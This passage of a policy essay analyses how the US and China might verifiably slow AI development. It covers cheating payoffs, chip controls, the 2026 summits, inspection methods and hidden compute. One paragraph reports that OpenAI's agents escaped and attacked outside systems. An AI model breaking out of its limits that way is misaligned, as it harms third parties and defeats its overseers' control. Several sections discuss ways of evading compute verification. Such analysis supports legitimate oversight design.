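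Gan's formula shows why the difference between these positions matters. Suppose, using invented shares, that chip controls would leave China with only 20 percent of control in an open race. A deal could preserve that imbalance or split control equally. Under either deal, China would get a payoff of 3.2 if it cheated successfully.

| Bargain | China keeps the deal | China cheats and is caught | Chance of detection needed to deter China |
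|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, equal deal | 2.5 | 1.0 | 32% |
| Stronger United States, deal preserves its advantage | 1.4 | 0.3 | 61% |
| Stronger United States, equal deal | 2.5 | 0.3 | 24% |

If a deal preserves a large American advantage, China has little to lose by cheating, so inspectors would have to be much better at catching violations. The easiest deal for China to keep is an equal one whose failure would lead to a race in which export controls limit its access to chips. This supports Goldstein and Salib's argument.

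But an equal deal gives the United States more reason to cheat. It would get 3.2 from cheating, compared with 2.5 from keeping an equal deal and about 3.6 from keeping one that preserved its advantage. A throttled China would struggle to deter American cheating, because it would get less from resuming the race (0.3) than from continuing to wait (0.6). Beijing would need another way to retaliate, such as withholding raw materials.

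A threat to slow China's AI development could fail at several stages. Washington would first have to show that it can carry out the threat. Chip controls take a year or more to affect new models, and even strict enforcement might add only a few months to China's lag. And the United States has already imposed much of what it could threaten, including the November rule on remote access.

A deal would also have to offer relief that Beijing wants. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chip industry. If Beijing prefers self-reliance to American chips, an offer to lift the controls would matter less to it.

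Beijing would also have to believe that the relief would last. Washington has reversed its chip policy before, and it could restore the controls once Chinese developers had slowed down. The relief would also make cheating easier, since more chips would let a secret programme catch up sooner. Renting chips to China would be safer than selling them, because the provider could cut off access if China broke the agreement.

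*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025) proposed a broader version of this exchange, a "Secure Chips Agreement" inspired by the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries would join partly to keep their access to advanced chips, and the United States could loosen its restrictions on China if it could verify China's assurances. The paper acknowledges that critics may think it unfair to let some countries have a dangerous technology and not others.

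### What the two governments have done

Two days after Amodei published his September essay, China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", Stan reports. The ministry treated the essay as if it were White House policy, though it was a chief executive's personal blog post.

The reply rejected Amodei's terms, but other Chinese responses left room for talks. In the state-run Global Times, the trade researcher Zhou Mi criticised American "zero-sum thinking" but called for coordination, "especially among major economies". The Chinese government has also shown concern about losing control of AI in other settings. A proposal that did not also aim to widen the American lead might therefore be better received.

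Just before President Xi visited Washington later that month, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that the two leaders might cooperate on its most dangerous risks. The result was close to this assessment. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the governments agreed to set up a channel to handle AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The three-day summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

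An incident channel could be useful even if neither country slows down. If an American company's agents escaped and attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems in July, Washington could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered an attack. Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay. The channel does not limit what either country may build, so it does not reduce the pressure to race.

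Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no AI should carry out major military operations autonomously. He also said that American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The administration evidently sees no conflict between agreeing with China on limits to military AI and competing with it in civilian AI.

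There is less evidence of a wider agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails but gave no terms. It also reported that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without going into a definition, which a treaty limiting superintelligence would need. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) found no new agreement on advanced technology.

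The meeting did not loosen the chip controls either. The H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and Washington had tightened the rules on remote access days before the meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw these curbs as a test of the improved relationship. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and the leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

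### What inspectors would have to check

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is one of the more detailed proposals for a mutual slowdown. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its compute and make its research transparent. Inspectors would count the chips and audit the data centres, and companies could train models only in audited clusters.

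| What inspectors check | How they could check it | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, a registry and physical counts | Smuggled chips have no reliable records |
| Data centres | Satellite and infrared images, power meters | Power use gives only indirect evidence of what the chips are doing |
| Training runs | Secure features in chips, repeat runs of sampled work | The methods are still immature |
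| Developers | Evaluators on site | They would see trade and military secrets |

IFP describes several ways to check how chips are being used without exposing a company's secrets. Inspectors could meter a data centre's power draw to infer whether it was training a model or answering users' questions. They could also rerun a small, random sample of its calculations to see whether the results matched what the operator had declared. Or a trusted AI system could examine confidential files, report only whether the operator had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory.

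None of these methods is ready. IFP's optimistic estimate is that barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification. If the two governments wanted a reliable agreement today, they would probably have to accept large-scale inspections or shut down whole data centres. Shutting them down would be easier to check, but it would also stop harmless uses of AI.

Anthropic already has evaluators working on site, but a Chinese evaluator at Anthropic, or an American one at Moonshot, would be a much greater security risk. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Gan cites, argue that arms control agreements are rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan does not include this risk in his monitoring costs, so an agreement may be harder to sustain than his example suggests.

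Under an agreement to slow down, American companies might face more inspections than Chinese ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips and an AI system that can do almost all remote work. China fears an American intelligence explosion and threatens war, so the two countries agree to let China verify that American development is moving slowly. Most of the monitoring takes place in the United States because China has so little compute. China might also receive older models or a share of the economic gains. A large American lead could result in this kind of deal as easily as one on American terms.

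### Hidden chips

Inspectors can check only the data centres they know about. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips equivalent to roughly a million H100s have reached China. Beijing may not know where all of them are, so even an honest declaration could be incomplete.

If inspectors located 95 percent of those chips, the missing 50,000 would still be more than the roughly 36,000 H800s a developer would need today to train a model as close to the frontier as DeepSeek V3 was in 2024. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, 36,000 chips would draw roughly 50 megawatts. A secret programme could spread them over several buildings, though this would slow training.

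The amount of hidden compute that matters also shrinks over time. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, work that takes 36,000 chips today would take about 13,000 a year from now. IFP suggests that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, in which case 3,600 would be enough. A fixed limit on undeclared chips would therefore become less safe every year, even if nobody acquired more.

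IFP wants American intelligence agencies to use satellite images, intercepted communications, informants and chip sales records to look for undeclared data centres, much as they track nuclear material. It also wants BIS to use sales data to keep a registry of AI chips. Export licensing creates records that inspectors can use, but an export ban encourages buyers to buy from smugglers, who leave no reliable records.

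Both countries' developers also use large amounts of compute in third countries, so a deal between Washington and Beijing would leave that compute unchecked unless host countries such as Malaysia and Singapore helped to enforce it. The host governments would have to let inspectors into data centres owned by foreign companies.

### The employees' letter and the work it calls for

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling on the US government to support work on these problems. The letter asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. The signatories know the industry well and could lose money if it slowed, which makes their request more credible than a similar one from a competitor.

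IFP finds that the letter makes three claims without specifically justifying any of them: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would pose serious risks, and being able to pace development is a good response. After its own review, IFP concludes that the first claim is uncertain but has empirical support, and that the other two are plausible but hard to measure. It thinks this is enough to justify preparation.

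IFP therefore recommends that CAISI and the industry jointly lead a consortium to develop verification technology. In the most ambitious proposed competition, teams would each receive a small computing cluster and make mock agreements with one another. They could win prizes by breaking an agreement without being caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for testing this technology might cost tens of millions of dollars, which is less than Anthropic earns in a day.

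The consortium would also build a data centre whose work outsiders could verify from start to finish. As a model for the research, IFP cites Project Vela, an American programme to check whether the Soviet Union was complying with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. IFP expects any agreement to depend heavily on intelligence agencies until the new methods work.

IFP proposes using the AI dialogue that began in September to write shared guidelines for automated research and to discuss which verification methods both countries would accept. There is some precedent, since companies from both countries signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Neither government would weaken its position by holding such talks, but the talks would not test whether either was willing to slow down.

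In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, an international agreement comes before serious domestic regulation, but in August the group wrote that it may be good to start with domestic rules and expand them later. US rules would also slow China somewhat, even without a deal, because Chinese companies copy American models. Such rules may also have public support. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

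Domestic rules would also let American regulators try out meters, audits and on-site evaluators before asking China to accept them. Washington could protect most of the American lead by enforcing the inspections first and delaying the strictest limits on research until both countries had agreed to them.
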